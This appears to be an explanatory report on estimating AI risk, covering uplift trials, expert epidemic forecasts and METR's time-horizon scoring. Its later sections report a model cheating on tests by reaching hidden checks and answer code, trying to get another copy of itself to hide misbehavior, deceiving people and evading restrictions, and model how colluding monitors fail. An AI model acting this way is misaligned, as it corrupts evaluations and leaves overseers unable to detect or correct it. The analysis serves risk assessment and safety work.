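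AI generally produced no statistically significant uplift in completing a whole attack. Nearly everyone failed the two harder attacks with or without AI, which leaves little room to measure a difference. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 points for people with technical experience.

This trial left the models' safeguards in place, while the laboratory trial with novices removed them, so the two results are not directly comparable. Half of the participants with AI had requests refused, and 40 percent of that half had to follow up at least three times. The result therefore applies to attackers who face working safeguards, and someone with an unrestricted model might do better.

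AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack, and Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them basic skills and the motivation to continue. In a model like the one by Murray and colleagues, such help would mainly increase the number of attackers rather than their chance of success.

Before there were trials, researchers asked experts for estimates. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes a workshop to which researchers invited twenty specialists in AI and cybersecurity. The experts estimated how likely a criminal group would be to develop and deploy malware successfully if it had an AI model that could solve hacking puzzles of a given difficulty. From their answers, the researchers concluded that the models of the time might raise the likelihood of success by 5 to 10 percent.

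For a group that starts with a 20 percent chance, that could mean 21 or 22 percent if the increase is proportional, or 25 to 30 percent if it is in percentage points. Over four steps, a proportional increase of 10 percent at each step would multiply the overall chance by 1.46, while going from 20 to 30 percent at each step would multiply it by about five. An assessor who multiplies such estimates together has to know which kind of increase the experts meant.

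No result from the RAND trial is precise enough to show whether the human experts or the AI gave more accurate estimates for Murray and colleagues' ransomware model.

### Forecasts of an epidemic

Estimates of the overall risk from biological weapons rest only on judgment. The largest collection of these judgments is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 people with strong forecasting records, for the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and then how their estimates would change under various assumptions.

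| Assumption | Median expert's forecast for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row are closed models protected against attempts to bypass their refusals, and a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The experts thought these would remove about 90 percent of the added risk. If they are right, a developer that assumes no safeguards is making one of the most influential assumptions in the estimate.

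The second and third rows seem inconsistent, because an AI that let half of all untrained people make influenza would be far more alarming than one that did well on a written test, yet the median forecast for it is slightly lower. The difference is small and the forecasts varied widely, so it may be noise, but it suggests that the experts were not reasoning consistently from test scores to laboratory skill to an epidemic.

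Most of the experts also expected that AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. When the institute checked with SecureBio, it found that o3 had already matched them by April 2025. Given that result, the experts' answers, taken literally, implied a risk of 1.5 percent a year, five times their starting figure.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a second survey, which the institute ran after Active Site approached it in August 2025. The 77 respondents again gave a median of 0.3 percent, although o3 had passed the test months before. They were a different panel, and the event was slightly broader, since it also included outbreaks that cause at least $1 trillion in damage. Even so, it seems that people who forecast a fivefold increase in risk from a hypothetical test result may not raise their forecasts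 that much when the result occurs.

This panel also predicted the outcome of the laboratory trial before anyone knew it:

| Group | Internet only | With AI | Implied uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters with strong records | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.25 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The virologists' forecast success rates were the furthest off, and Parry and colleagues rank them last. Yet their implied uplift of 1.3 is the closest to the 1.42 that Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical task. They overestimated novices more than AI. A risk estimate needs both the success rate and the uplift, because the added harm depends on how many people could succeed without AI and how much AI multiplies that number.

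The full panel's uplift of 2.25 lies inside the trial's confidence interval, so the trial is consistent with it. But the trial did refute the prediction that 27 percent of the AI group would succeed. Only four of the 77 people in that group succeeded, which would almost never happen if each had a 27 percent chance.

After learning the trial's result, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second time lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. This change is modest for such a surprising result, but it seems reasonable given how little the trial could rule out.

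The institute also asked about hypothetical trials with better models. If 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent succeeded without it, the median forecast was 0.7 percent. If half succeeded with AI, it was 1.3 percent. A fivefold increase in laboratory success went with roughly a doubling of the forecast risk, and a tenfold increase with roughly a quadrupling.

These answers make sense if only part of the risk depends on novices. The forecasts cover any outbreak that people cause, including accidents in professional laboratories. Suppose a share f of the 0.3 percent rises in proportion to novices' success and the rest stays the same. With a fivefold rise:

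0.3 × (1 − f) + 0.3 × f × 5 = 0.7, so f is about one third

The tenfold case gives nearly the same share, 37 percent. An assessor who instead multiplied the entire outbreak risk by five would get 1.5 percent, about twice the panel's estimate. The error comes from applying the uplift to risks it does not affect, not from choosing a cautious value for the uplift.

### One model, three measurements

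Some threat models depend mainly on how much an AI system can do without human help. METR measures this with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on its tests by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the instructions ruled out. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested in the same way.

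METR then had to decide how to score those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | beyond the tests' reliable range |

The choice changes the answer at least 24-fold with the same model and the same data. Leaving the attempts out removed all the results for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide, with an upper end of more than five years of full-time work.

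METR usually counts cheating as failure. That is a sensible way to measure whether a model can do its assigned task, but it is not the cautious choice for a risk estimate, because a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly. For some threats, cheating is also the relevant skill. A system that finds information its testers tried to hide has shown a skill relevant to hacking, whether or not it wrote the program they asked for.

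Counting every cheat as a success overstates the model's ability, since most work outside a test has no hidden answer to find. METR did not treat any of the three numbers as robust. Based on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI supplied, it judged that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing systems and could not fully automate AI research.

This makes the final judgment less sensitive to one scoring rule, but it moves the uncertainty to evidence that is harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review did not alter its conclusions and that readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

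An analyst could not fix the problem by using the 95th percentile of one row. The top of the first interval is 40 hours, far below the second method's best estimate of 71 hours. As with the choice between a straight line and a curve for cancer risk, the largest uncertainty comes from the choice of method, and no single method's interval includes it.

### When the model gets around the test

The cheating also tested evaluators' usual assumption that a model can reach only what they give it. In METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about a hidden set of checks in one task and found hidden code that described the expected answer in another. Anyone who had assumed that this material was out of reach would have erred on the unsafe side, as Fukushima's designers did about the height of the sea.

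The testers learned something about the model's behavior that they would not have learned from its score, as in the cybersecurity-test incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating.

A failure of isolation can inflate or deflate the capability score, depending on how the testers treat cheating. It also casts doubt on the safeguards, because a model that looks for ways around the limits of a test may also look for ways around the limits on its use. Since one failure can affect both, an assessor who gave the score and the safeguards separate margins and assumed their errors were unrelated would have too narrow a distribution.

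OpenAI also told METR about incidents during its internal use of the model. In some, the model tried to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior. The model also tried to deceive people or get around restrictions at a higher rate. METR does not give the number of cases.

Attempts to recruit another copy matter for any plan that uses one AI system to check another. Suppose a monitor misses 10 percent of serious incidents and a second monitor also misses 10 percent. If their errors are independent, both miss 1 percent. But if half of the incidents that get past the first monitor involve a model that has persuaded the second to stay silent, both miss

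0.1 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 5.5 percent

That is more than five times as many. Doubling both monitors' assumed miss rates to 20 percent, while still treating them as independent, would give a combined miss rate of 4 percent, which would not cover the shared failure.

METR found the incidents partly reassuring because OpenAI had noticed and shared them. This suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more dangerous behavior, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR added that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much *less*, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

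It is defensible to treat frequent incidents as evidence that monitoring works and rare ones as possible evidence that it has failed, but the number of incidents alone is then a poor guide to the risk. A developer would need to estimate separately how many incidents the monitors miss, for example by planting known cases and counting how many they find.

### Why AI is harder to check than a chemical

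AI models change too quickly for studies of them to build on one another as studies of benzene do, since benzene is as potent today as it was in 1978. METR reports that developers released four leading models during the laboratory trial. Participants received GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last few days. The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people full-time for more than a year, while companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

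The co-author who wrote METR's post wants trials about twice a year, so that researchers can check the quicker computer-based tests against them. This would help, but a margin based on the last trial would still shrink between trials. If a model has a third of the capability a threshold requires, and capability on that measure doubles every six months, the margin is gone in less than ten months. Even an unchanged model can become more useful as people learn to use it and build tools around it.

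Unlike a chemical, an attacker can also choose a route. Suppose three methods of attack are each equally likely to have a 1 percent or a 10 percent chance of success, independently of one another. The average chance of success is 5.5 percent. An attacker who can tell which method is best will succeed almost 9 percent of the time, because at least one of the three will usually have the 10 percent chance. An assessor who estimates each method without bias and averages the results will therefore understate the risk from a well-informed attacker. This is a reason for some caution, but not for setting every input at its upper bound.

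Nobody appears yet to have taken a developer's own estimate of the risk from an AI system and found its percentile in a simulated distribution, as Burmaster and Harris did with New Jersey's official figure in their chloroform study. Murray and colleagues produced distributions of harm but had no official number to compare with them, and developers mostly publish thresholds and verbal ratings. How far cautious assumptions compound in developers' estimates is therefore unknown.

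The epidemic forecasts illustrate how hard the comparison would be. In the second survey, a quarter of respondents put the risk at 0.005 percent or less and a quarter at 1 percent or more, a 200-fold range. If an agency adopted 1 percent as its official figure, a critic who agreed with the lowest quarter could call it 200 times too high. Yet it would be only 3.3 times the median forecast. It would also be at most about three times the mean, because the higher forecasts pull the mean up to at least about 0.33 percent.
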